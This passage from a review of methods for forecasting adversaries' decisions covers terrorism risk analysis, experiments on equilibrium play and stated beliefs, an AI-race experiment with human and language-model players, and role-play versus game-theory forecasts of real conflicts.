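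The attacker's research matters only if it could change which attack is better. If it could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, B would be the better attack whatever the attacker found, so the defender should protect only against B. When the attacker can thoroughly investigate both attacks, Brown and Cox assume that the attacker chooses A if A will work, B if only B will, and neither if both would fail. The table gives the expected deaths based on their numbers.

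| Defense | No useful research | Research on B only | Research on A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light on both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know what research is possible, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defense whose worst result is least bad. Here that means defending both targets lightly, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. A decision analyst would ask how likely each column is. If the only doubt is whether the attacker can investigate B, splitting the defense is better when the chance that they can is above 62.5%. At a chance of 10%, the robust rule would still split the defense, leading to about 50,000 more expected deaths than the better option. The rule is therefore better suited to a defender who has no idea what the attacker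 can find out than to one who can estimate the chance.

Brown and Cox also draw the surprising conclusion from the third column that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both attacks, but with no defense, expected deaths are 720,000 in that case, compared with 600,000 when the attacker learns nothing. An attack is less likely when the attacker can investigate both, since there is a 28% chance that the attacker finds both plans hopeless and stays home, but every attack that does occur succeeds.

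Past data can mislead for a similar reason. In another of their invented examples, the defender has records of about 2,100 attacks and sees only the bottom row of the table below. The attackers also know which attackers were elite and which were ordinary.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
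| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group succeeds about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. Suppose the defender strengthens defenses against type A and everyone switches to type B. An analyst using the bottom row would predict that the overall success rate will fall from 29% to 11%, but if each group keeps its own success rate with type B, the overall rate will rise to about 49%. (The 91% comes from only eleven attacks, so a real analyst would be less sure.) A model with decision nodes would produce the same error if the analyst filled it with the pooled success rates.

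A different problem arises if the attacker can read the defender's ranking of likely attacks. The attacker may avoid the top-ranked attacks because the defender will be ready for them, which makes the ranking self-defeating. An attacker who is unsure what will work may instead copy the attack ranked most likely to succeed. The ranking is then self-fulfilling, and Brown and Cox point out that a random ranking would have been just as accurate. This problem was less pressing for the 2006 assessment, which was classified, than it would be for a published forecast.

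### Running several methods on one case

Two later papers compared the approaches by calculation. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) built a defender-attacker-defender model with chance nodes for uncertainties such as whether the authorities detect an attack, and demonstrated it on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data. Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, said in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009) that treating adversaries' decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate the risk.

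The two-agent example can show both effects. If experts gave agent 2 a 60% chance, an event tree would rank it as the greater risk, with 2,400 expected deaths to agent 1's 2,000, but a damage-maximizing terrorist would choose agent 1. The event tree's total of 4,400 expected deaths is also below the 5,000 that this terrorist would kill. The total can never exceed the deaths from the deadliest agent, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The lower figure is an underestimate only if terrorists maximize damage and know how to. If they often choose the less deadly agent, the decision model overestimates the risk.

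Parnell and his coauthors said that "assessing probabilities of attacker decisions will not increase our security", but kept probabilistic methods for judging attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack. Ezell and Andrew Collins also replied to them in a one-page note.

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied event trees, decision trees, game theory and several other methods to the same illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that assigning probabilities to an attacker's choices is complex, especially when the attacker adapts to the defender's decisions. Adversarial risk analysis and related methods break this assessment into smaller judgments and show explicitly how the risk shifts when the defender acts.

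Because each method is applied to the same problem, such a comparison can show how much the advice depends on the method. If every method recommends the same defense, a department doesn't need to settle whether to model terrorists as chance events or decision makers. But the bomb-smuggling example is hypothetical, so there is no outcome against which to score the forecasts. Bioterrorism attacks have been rare, so they provide little evidence either. A method that lets the attacker adapt is more realistic if real attackers adapt in the way the model assumes, which is an empirical question about human behavior.

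Merrick and Leclerc (2016), in *Modeling Adversaries in Counterterrorism Decisions Using Prospect Theory*, doubt that attackers maximize expected utility. They note that the earlier approaches all assume this, while experiments show that unaided people depart from it in regular ways, for instance by responding too little to differences in probability. A small departure of this kind would be enough to change the advice in Brown and Cox's example, even where the attacker can do no research. An attacker who always prefers a 60% chance of success to a 30% chance will choose B, and the defender should protect against B alone. If the attacker would choose A more than one time in five, the defender should protect against both.

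## Laboratory experiments on how people and language models play

Merrick and Leclerc doubted that attackers maximize expected utility. Experimenters can test such doubts, at least on volunteers, by checking whether people play equilibrium strategies, as a Nash forecast assumes, and whether they best-respond to the beliefs they state, as adversarial risk analysis usually assumes. A person can do either without the other, by best-responding to a mistaken belief or by picking the equilibrium action for an unrelated reason.

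### Do people play equilibrium strategies?

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games. Each game gave both players two actions, like the game between the two labs, and had at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. Participants recruited online each played 20 different games, with a new opponent every time and without learning the results of earlier games, so the data show how people play a game they have never seen before.

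One study tested how well several models predicted the share of people who would choose each action in games outside the data used to fit them. On the study's scale, 0% is the accuracy of predicting an even split in every game, and 100% is the accuracy of a neural network trained on people's choices. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model in which people take one step of strategic reasoning, make mistakes and dislike risk scored 82%. Another, in which people take two steps of reasoning and may misjudge how likely their opponents are to make mistakes, scored 86%.

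The 22% score overstates Nash equilibrium's accuracy. In the 2024 preprint of the study, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, the score reflects only how well the equilibrium forecasts track differences between games. Their mean squared error was 0.1625, compared with 0.0875 for predicting an even split every time. Equilibrium forecasts do badly on this measure because they often give one action a probability of 100%. If 70% of people choose that action, a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0.09, while a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.04. In a game with two actions, the 100% forecast is more accurate than an even split only when more than 75% of people play the equilibrium action.

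The more successful models use "quantal response", in which people choose better actions more often but not always. Suppose lab B takes one step of reasoning and thinks A is equally likely to pace or race. B's expected payoff is then 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing. In the model, B races with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5η)), where η measures how strongly B responds to differences in payoff. B races 50% of the time if η is 0 and 73% of the time if η is 2, and the probability approaches 100% as η grows.

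One might conclude that equilibrium failed because people reason for only a step or two. But the preprint also tested quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone makes mistakes of this kind and correctly expects everyone else to make them. It scored 76.5%, against 77.5% for one step of reasoning with the same kind of mistakes. In these games, then, the costly assumption in Nash equilibrium is that people never make mistakes, and much less depends on whether their beliefs about each other are consistent. (The comparison favors the models with mistakes in one way, since the researchers could estimate η from thousands of decisions. Nobody has such data on AI labs.)

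The number of mistakes people make depends on the game. When Zhu and colleagues let neural networks adjust the number of reasoning steps and the amount of error to each game, accuracy rose to 97%. People made more mistakes when reaching equilibrium took more reasoning steps and when one player could win much more than the other. They made fewer when an equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff, as joint pacing does for the two labs.

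A forecaster still has to consider how people think about their opponents. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) built a neural network that cannot both form beliefs about an opponent and respond to those beliefs, because it first reduces the two players' payoffs in each outcome to a single number. It predicted people's choices far worse than a network without this restriction. The difference disappeared when the researchers added simulated players who best-respond to the network's predictions.

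Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found much more support for equilibrium. In ten games, each with three actions per player and a single equilibrium, 70.2% of actions matched the equilibrium, compared with a third expected from random choice. In constant-sum games, where the players divide a fixed total, 78% matched, and equilibrium predicted actions better than simple level-k models did.

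An earlier working paper, Rey-Biel (2005), *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, has the clearest design and covers only constant-sum games. The players were 80 students at University College London, none of them economists, and each pair had £12 to divide. About 80% of their actions matched the equilibrium. They also guessed how many of the ten people in the opposite role would choose each action, and on average expected 58% of them to choose the equilibrium one. Their subjective forecasts of equilibrium play were therefore about 22 percentage points too low on average, while a forecast that everyone would play the equilibrium would have been about 20 points too high.

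Some of this success may have little to do with predicting opponents. In constant-sum games like these, the equilibrium action also has the best guaranteed payoff. In one of Rey-Biel's games, the equilibrium action pays one player £5 and the other £7 whatever the opponent does, so a cautious student could choose it without thinking about the opponent. Rey-Biel acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this caution from equilibrium reasoning. The two give different forecasts in the two-lab game. Racing guarantees a lab 2 and pacing guarantees nothing, so a cautious lab races, while equilibrium allows either choice. The labs are also not dividing a fixed total, since both do better if both pace. The 78% figure is therefore more relevant to two firms fighting over a fixed market than to two labs that share a risk of disaster.

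Other experiments found very different rates of equilibrium play. The working paper cites 68% in one set of games with three actions each, between 11% and 28% in another set that needed three rounds of elimination or had no dominated actions, and 35% in an experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker that was much like Rey-Biel's. Rey-Biel suggests that his result may differ from theirs because his games were constant-sum, because he asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities, or because he used single-digit payoffs. If such details matter this much, no single rate of equilibrium play applies to games in general.

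### Do they act on the beliefs they state?

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games with three actions each and say what they expected their opponents to do. In the working-paper version, they report that in nearly half of the games, on average, a player's action was not the best response to the belief that player had stated. The players seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they stated beliefs than when they chose actions, so their actions could imply a less thoughtful opponent than the one they had predicted.

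Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list average best-response rates from seven earlier experiments, ranging from 52% for Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker to 89% in an experiment with two actions per player. These rates are not directly comparable, because a player who chooses at random best-responds half the time with two actions and a third of the time with three. A rough correction assumes that some players always best-respond and the rest choose at random. Under that assumption, 78% of players best-respond in the two-action experiment. In the three-action experiments, the share is about half for Rey-Biel, where the average rate was 67.2%, and 28% for Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker.

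Wolff and Folli's explanation is that people are often unsure what they believe. In their model, a person has a range of possible beliefs and may draw on a different one each time. Suppose lab B's estimate of the chance that A will pace varies evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.7, just above the 2/3 threshold, so a standard model predicts that B will always pace. But B acts on whichever estimate comes to mind when it chooses, so it paces only 58% of the time. If the estimate varied between 0.2 and 0.6, B would always race despite its uncertainty, because every estimate would be below the threshold.

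Wolff and Folli had 55 people choose one of four labeled boxes in each of 24 rounds. They won €7 if their box differed from the one that a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment had chosen. After choosing, they estimated the probability that the other person had chosen each box. About 68% of their choices were best responses to these estimates, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. In a further experiment, people often gave different probabilities when the researchers asked again seven seconds later, with no new information. Choices were less consistent with stated beliefs when people were more uncertain, even after the researchers accounted for how little some mistakes cost.

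People may also have goals that their monetary payoffs leave out. *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games* (Yun Wang, 2015) reports an experiment on a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. In one version, both can gain by continuing past the equilibrium stopping point. Players in this version were less likely than players in a constant-sum version to choose the action that maximized their expected earnings given their stated beliefs. Some may have been trying to reach the outcome that was good for both, in which case their actions were sensible and the monetary payoffs left out part of what they wanted. Two labs that could both gain from pacing are in a situation closer to this version than to the constant-sum one.

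### Forecasting from beliefs that people may not act on

These results create a problem for any method that infers actions from beliefs, such as adversarial risk analysis. Suppose A knows that lab B's chief executive believes there is a 75% chance that A will pace. With the original payoffs, B's best response is to pace, so the method gives *p* = 1. If labs acted on such beliefs only 75% of the time, *p* would be 0.75 and A should still pace. If they did so 57% of the time, the rate in one set of two-action games on Wolff and Folli's list, A should race. A's decision therefore depends on how reliably B acts on its belief, even when A knows exactly what that belief is.

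An analyst can allow for a rival's mistakes by making the rival's response uncertain. When A was unsure about B's payoffs and beliefs, adversarial risk analysis gave a 0.20 probability that B would pace, while Bayes-Nash equilibrium gave 0. If B chooses its best response only 70% of the time, the adversarial risk analysis forecast becomes 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38 and the equilibrium forecast becomes 0.30. The methods then differ by 8 percentage points instead of 20. When people often make mistakes, estimating how often they do so matters more than choosing between the methods. This fits the results of Gomez and colleagues, whose formulas improved on direct forecasts only when the formulas allowed for some error or uncertainty.

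The inconsistency is also a problem for direct assessment. When asked what they expect from A, B's managers may state a more careful belief than the one they will act on. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players did this even though they had no reason to mislead anyone. A forecaster with a record of B's past actions should give it more weight than B's stated expectations, at least when the past decisions were similar to the one being forecast.

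### Experience and repetition

Equilibrium should predict better after people have played a game many times, because they can see what others do, drop actions with low payoffs and learn what their opponents expect of them. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem requires this last kind of knowledge.

In the earlier work that Rey-Biel reviews, equilibrium received substantial support in repeated games with two actions per player. In repeated games with four, five or six actions, it did even worse than in unrepeated games with two or three. Experience therefore seems to help when the game is simple enough to learn. Opponents also have to behave steadily enough for their past play to be informative, and AI labs probably don't, because their products, leaders and finances change every few months.

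More information about opponents did not, on average, make players' actions more consistent with their beliefs either, although Wolff and Folli had expected it to. They showed their players anywhere from 0 to 360 choices by people in the earlier experiment. Their explanation is that information makes people more certain when it agrees with what they already thought, while contradictory information makes them less certain unless there is a great deal of it. A lab that has long expected its rival to race may therefore act less predictably, at least for a while, after seeing some evidence of restraint.

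### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, matched participants in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technology race. Players could watch and respond to their rival, unlike in the matrix games, where they chose only once. In every round both chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level.

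A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%. A loser faced no setback and kept the earnings from each round.

If players must play safe in every round or unsafe in every round, their expected earnings over an average race of nine rounds are as follows, where *r* is the maximum risk.

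| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − *r*) | 68 × (1 − *r*) |

Mutual safety is an equilibrium when 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − *r*), which requires a maximum risk, *r*, of at least about 51.5%. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when 68 × (1 − *r*) is at least 5.4, which requires a maximum risk of at most about 92.1%. Mutual unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium below 51.5%, both are equilibria between the two values, and mutual safety is the only equilibrium above 92.1%. A forecaster using this table would expect unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10% and could not choose between the two equilibria at 60% or 90%.

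The equilibrium prediction changes if players can copy their rival's last move. Always playing safe is then no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival who plays unsafe once and then copies will finish half a step ahead with very little risk. Mutual unsafe play also becomes less stable, because a player who starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival will finish just behind and avoid the setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, this player expects 16.6, compared with 6.8 from playing unsafe throughout and tying. With these strategies added, the equilibrium prediction is constant unsafe play at 10% and 60%, and constant safe play at 90%, where both players start safe and copy each other.

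Participants' choices were less extreme than the equilibrium with copying predicted. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A forecast of 58% for every group would have been off by at most 6 points, while the equilibrium with copying was off by 36 to 56 points.

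Even the lower rate of unsafe play at the two higher risks is uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group later, after participants had behaved differently from what the researchers originally predicted. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The 10% group differs significantly from each of the others in simple comparisons, but the risk level has no statistically significant effect in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

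The study's title refers to a further analysis that the researchers had not planned. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third, which would raise a 50% probability to about 57%. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which a player had already been unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a lab will cut corners if it falls behind.

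The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next choice. When the players were level and one had just chosen safe, the odds that this player would now choose unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen unsafe. In the researchers' planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs choosing unsafe more often than others throughout, the odds were only about 33% higher, and the difference was no longer quite statistically significant. But some pairs may choose unsafe more often because the players copy each other, so this analysis could understate the effect.

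Each participant had chosen among gambles before the race, but these choices did not predict unsafe play, so measuring the players' attitudes to risk would not have helped an adversarial risk analyst here. Someone watching the race would also have struggled to predict the next move. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, trained a model to predict each choice from both players' previous moves, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe choices, was 54%, against 50% for guessing.

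### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game, with the same model running both companies in each race. The table compares how often five of the language models played unsafe with how often the participants did and with the predictions of an evolutionary model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
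| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Over the first five rounds, the averages for the seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while the average for people was 56%. Someone who used a single model to predict the participants could have been almost 40 points too low or 27 points too high, depending on the model.

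Claude Opus 5 played much more as game theory predicts. It chose the unsafe option almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its average unsafe rate of 33% across the three risk levels suggests that it mostly played safe at 60% too. In the simple game without copying, these choices match an equilibrium at every risk level, and where there are two equilibria, they match the one with the higher payoff for both players. However, they would have been a poor forecast of the human participants' choices at all three levels.

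GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 54% of the time, the closest of the models to the human average, but players with similar averages can still behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into 11 common patterns. All 11 appeared among the people, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them. In models trained to predict players' choices, the rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight for people, 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe only 22% of the time, so even a language model that responds to similar information can give a bad forecast of how often people take risks.

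The instructions given to a model can affect its play more than anything in the game. When the researchers told models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk, the boldest description produced 50 to 98 percentage points more unsafe play than the most cautious one. Among people, risk attitude, measured by their choice among gambles, had almost no relation to how they played. An analyst who simulates a rival by telling a model that the rival's chief executive loves risk will probably get reckless play. That recklessness comes from the analyst's own description and is not independent evidence about the chief executive.

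It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Changing the story and replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q could also change its choices, although the game stayed the same. Larger models probably do better on such tests, but the study does not show this.

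### Standing in for executives and officials

Zhu and colleagues' players could win a bonus of up to 50 cents, and players in the AI race could earn at most £5 beyond their fixed pay. Executives and officials have far more at stake, and they have staff, advisers and weeks to think, all of which should reduce careless mistakes. But they have no payoff table, and people in the experiments made more mistakes in more complicated games. It is hard to say which effect is larger. These experiments do not support a forecaster's assumption that a lab will be perfectly consistent because its leaders are clever.

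Stated beliefs could also be less useful for predicting what organizations do than what individuals do. The experimenters paid people for accurate beliefs, and those same people chose the actions. A chief executive who publicly predicts that a rival will race may be trying to persuade a government, and the board that makes the decision may disagree.

The AI race experiment is also limited because its setback affects only players who win or tie, which is why finishing just behind can be a good strategy. An AI disaster could harm the runner-up and everyone else too, so the participants' 56% is not a good estimate of how likely a real lab is to race. The finding that people respond to a rival's last move might carry over, since people behave similarly in many other repeated games. A forecaster could therefore give a lab a higher probability of racing after its rival races than after its rival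 paces, without copying the size of the difference from the experiment.

Language models are less direct evidence about human actors than volunteers are, because they may not play as even the volunteers do. They are useful for rehearsing an experiment or finding strategies that an analyst has overlooked, but Pham and colleagues do not treat them as replacements for human participants. If the actor is itself a language model, such as one that bids or negotiates for a company, tests of that model are direct evidence. The analyst would still need to test it with the company's own instructions, because a description of an executive changed the models' play so much.

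## Forecasts of decisions in real conflicts

Forecasters of real conflicts don't have the payoff tables that participants get in experiments, so they have to work out what each party wants before predicting what it will do. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, had different groups of people predict the decisions in six real conflicts. Game theorists were right 37% of the time, people using unaided judgment (mostly students) 28%, and groups who acted out the conflict 64%. Random guesses would have been right 27% of the time.

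One story behind the research concerns Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that wanted to know how a new wholesale market would behave after the government split up its generating business in 1999. The company had its executives play the managers of the competing generators. The executives acted so differently in these roles from how they had expected the market to behave that the company ignored the result. A manager later told Green that game theory had been "no help at all" and that the role-playing had correctly predicted what happened. This account relies on one manager's memory of a single market, but hardly anyone had run a proper test.

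### Eight disputes

Participants read a short description of a conflict, usually disguised, and picked the most likely decision from a list of three to six. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) dropped one of the original conflicts and added three. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

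| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players threaten to strike over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer asks a supermarket chain to sell its appliances | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company makes a hostile bid for a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
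| A steelmaker decides how many new plants to buy | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes the grading of her job | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over the Euphrates in 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and hospital managers dispute a pay rise | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The game theorists did better than the students in five conflicts, but did enough worse in the other three that the two groups had the same average. The game theorists were volunteers. For the first study, Green wrote to 558 people, most of them members of the Game Theory Society, and 21 sent forecasts. Their median experience was about six years, and they spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. Neither more experience nor more time was associated with better forecasts.

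In the role-plays, each student read a description of one role and adopted it before reading about the conflict. The nurses' dispute had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, whom the parties had to accept if they hadn't settled within 30 minutes. The students wore name badges, held meetings and bargained, typically for 45 minutes to an hour. Each group's decision was its forecast, and 18 of the 22 forecasts matched the real settlement.

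Role-play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If each method were equally likely to come out ahead in any conflict, role-play would lead in all eight only once in 256 times. Using the most common answer for each conflict improved accuracy further, to seven of the eight conflicts for role-play and three of the eight for game theorists. Before hearing these results, 77 academics, students and practitioners guessed how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-play and 30% for unaided novices.

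Green dropped the conflict that game theorists had predicted best. In it, the board of a drug company had to decide what to do about a product called Panalba, and its commercial interests conflicted with those of consumers. Of the game theorists, 84% predicted the decision, compared with 76% of the role-plays and 34% of the unaided forecasters. But the consumers took no part in the decision, so the board had nobody to bargain with. When Armstrong (2002) left this case out in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, the game theorists' average fell to 28%, about the same as chance, while role-play still scored 61%. The game theorists' lead over unaided judgment in the first study therefore came from a case closer to a single actor's decision than to a game. Knowing that the board would follow its own interests was useful there because doing so required little guessing about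 anyone else's next move.

### Imagining the other side and acting it out

In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes by asking people to think about how each party would see the situation before predicting its decision. Across nine conflicts, 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they treated as experts, were right 31% of the time, and 103 second-year students were right 33%. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time, and predictions from role-play by novices were right 60% of the time on the same conflicts.

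This result suggests that a sincere effort to see the rival's point of view adds little by itself. That should worry users of adversarial risk analysis, who also start by writing down the rival's decision as the rival would see it. But the participants did not put distributions on anyone's payoffs or calculate anything from them, so the result is not a test of the method.

Armstrong and Green attribute the success of role-play to its realism. A more specific explanation is that role-players don't have to predict a whole chain of reactions. Someone forecasting alone has to guess how the managers will answer the nurses' demand, how the nurses will take that answer, and so on. A forecaster who gets each of four steps right 80% of the time gets the whole chain right only 41% of the time. In a role-play, the players react to what the others actually do, which also avoids the regress of beliefs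 about beliefs. However, the studies did not isolate this effect, and role-players spent longer on the problem than most unaided forecasters.

Past cases can also inform a forecast. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) asked experts to list similar conflicts, rate how similar each was to the target, and say which of the listed outcomes each one matched. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. These forecasts were right 46% of the time in the eight conflicts, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgment. Accuracy was 60% when an expert had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but this is based on only 23 forecasts.

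In 22 cases the experts made a prediction that contradicted their own analogies. They were right 25% of the time, while the mechanical rule applied to the same analogies was right 45% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 40% when Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the analogies, apparently because the less similar cases diluted the best one. A decision analyst might have expected the opposite, because the full set of analogies can be used as a rough frequency. For example, if three of five similar disputes ended in a strike, the probability of a strike would be 0.6.

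The unaided experts in this study also add a group missing from the earlier comparison of trained game theorists with mostly untrained students. These experts worked on conflicts but did not necessarily know any game theory. They scored 32% on the eight disputes, practically the same as the game theorists' 31%.

### Did the game theorists use game theory?

Game theorists can forecast a decision without solving a game. Green asked the game theorists how they had reached their forecasts and had five economics students rate the answers from 0 to 10. The answers averaged 2.6 for evidence of game-theoretic knowledge and 2.2 for applying it. Forecasts whose explanations scored at least 3 for knowledge were right 48% of the time and the others 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Green later conceded that he had no evidence that the participants had built formal models, and suggested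 a study that would require participants to build them.

He defends this by saying that he wanted to know what a manager gets by asking a game theorist for help. The 31% is a fair answer to that question. It is much weaker evidence about equilibrium as a method, because an expert who gives a hunch after reading two pages is making a direct judgment. Some game theorists refused to take part for a related reason. One wrote that the theory's practical role was more to help people think through a situation than to compute its equilibrium. Another wrote that identifying a situation as a game of chicken does not let you predict what real players will do.

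The conflicts were also few and not randomly sampled. Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested in commentaries that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. Green (2002) maintained in his reply, *Embroiled in a conflict*, that the critics' concerns did not threaten his conclusion. He then chose the three new conflicts to resemble those that game theorists had tried to forecast in published work, such as disputes over shared resources. The game theorists' average score rose from 26% on the five older conflicts to 39% on the new ones, but the three new scores ranged from 0% to 75%, so their average can't show which kinds of conflict suit the theory.

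The independence of this research is also a concern, because Armstrong wrote the original descriptions of three of the eight conflicts and supplied much of the role-play data. He also expected reviewers to reject a paper that challenged existing beliefs, so he arranged for the journal to accept Green's first paper in advance, provided that Green answered any substantive concerns. Armstrong disclosed this arrangement and invited believers in game theory to repeat the work. As of 2005, Green could find no comparisons of reasonable alternatives other than his own and Armstrong's.

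### What a multiple-choice answer leaves out

The scores also depend on how the researchers divided up the possible outcomes. In the football dispute, 88% of the game theorists predicted a strike, but only 29% were marked right because the list separated short, medium and long strikes, and the real one was long. If the options had been "strike" and "no strike", this would have been one of their best results. To address the problem, Green had five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, on a scale from 0 to 10. This left the ranking unchanged, with role-play averaging 6.6, the game theorists' choices 4.3 and random choices 4.1.

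A forecast that names only one outcome also omits the forecaster's confidence, which decision makers often need. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. Unaided judgment gave a 12% chance that the parties would cancel their contract, and role-play gave 42%. Both methods made an agreement the most likely outcome, so both would have been wrong on a multiple-choice test, because the contract was cancelled. But a publisher who took precautions against any risk above 30% would have prepared for the cancellation only after the role-play.

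The eight conflicts allow a rough version of the same comparison. Suppose that the share of forecasts for an option is treated as its probability, and each method is scored by the squared difference between 1 and the probability it gave to what actually happened. The average is 0.18 for role-play, 0.51 for unaided judgment and 0.53 for game theorists. Spreading the probability evenly over the options scores 0.52, so as a source of probabilities the pooled opinions of game theorists were no better than admitting ignorance. (This simple score ignores how each method spread its remaining probability over the wrong options.)

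The game theorists could give probabilities, but in the first study only one did, and he gave zero to the outcome that occurred. In *Assessing probabilistic forecasts about particular situations*, Green (2008) later converted the available answers into probabilities and found that they were no more skilful than definite choices. That finding depends on his use of absolute errors. Someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance expects an absolute error of 0.48 from saying 60%, but only 0.40 from saying 100%. With squared errors, the expected scores are 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%. Because absolute-error scoring rewards people for pretending to be certain, a test of probability forecasts should not use it.

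### Bargaining models

Political scientists have gone further than the game theorists in these studies by building models that compute the result of a negotiation. The best known are those of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who began publishing forecasts with them in the 1980s. In his original approach, experts list everyone with a stake in a decision and estimate what outcome each player wants (as a position on a scale), how much influence it has, and how much it cares. The model then calculates which players would gain by pressing others to change position, and shifts the players' positions over several rounds. It thus predicts what players will do from experts' judgments of their motives and power, a division of work similar to that in adversarial risk analysis.

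Accounts of these models often quote an accuracy of about 90%, which comes from tests at the US Central Intelligence Agency. Stanley Feder, an analyst there, described the tests in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, in 1987. He reported that forecasts by the agency's traditional methods were also right about 90% of the time, but that the model was more precise, hitting the bull's-eye twice as often. The analysts' record shows that the questions were fairly easy to get roughly right, so the 90% figure alone is weak evidence of the model's skill.

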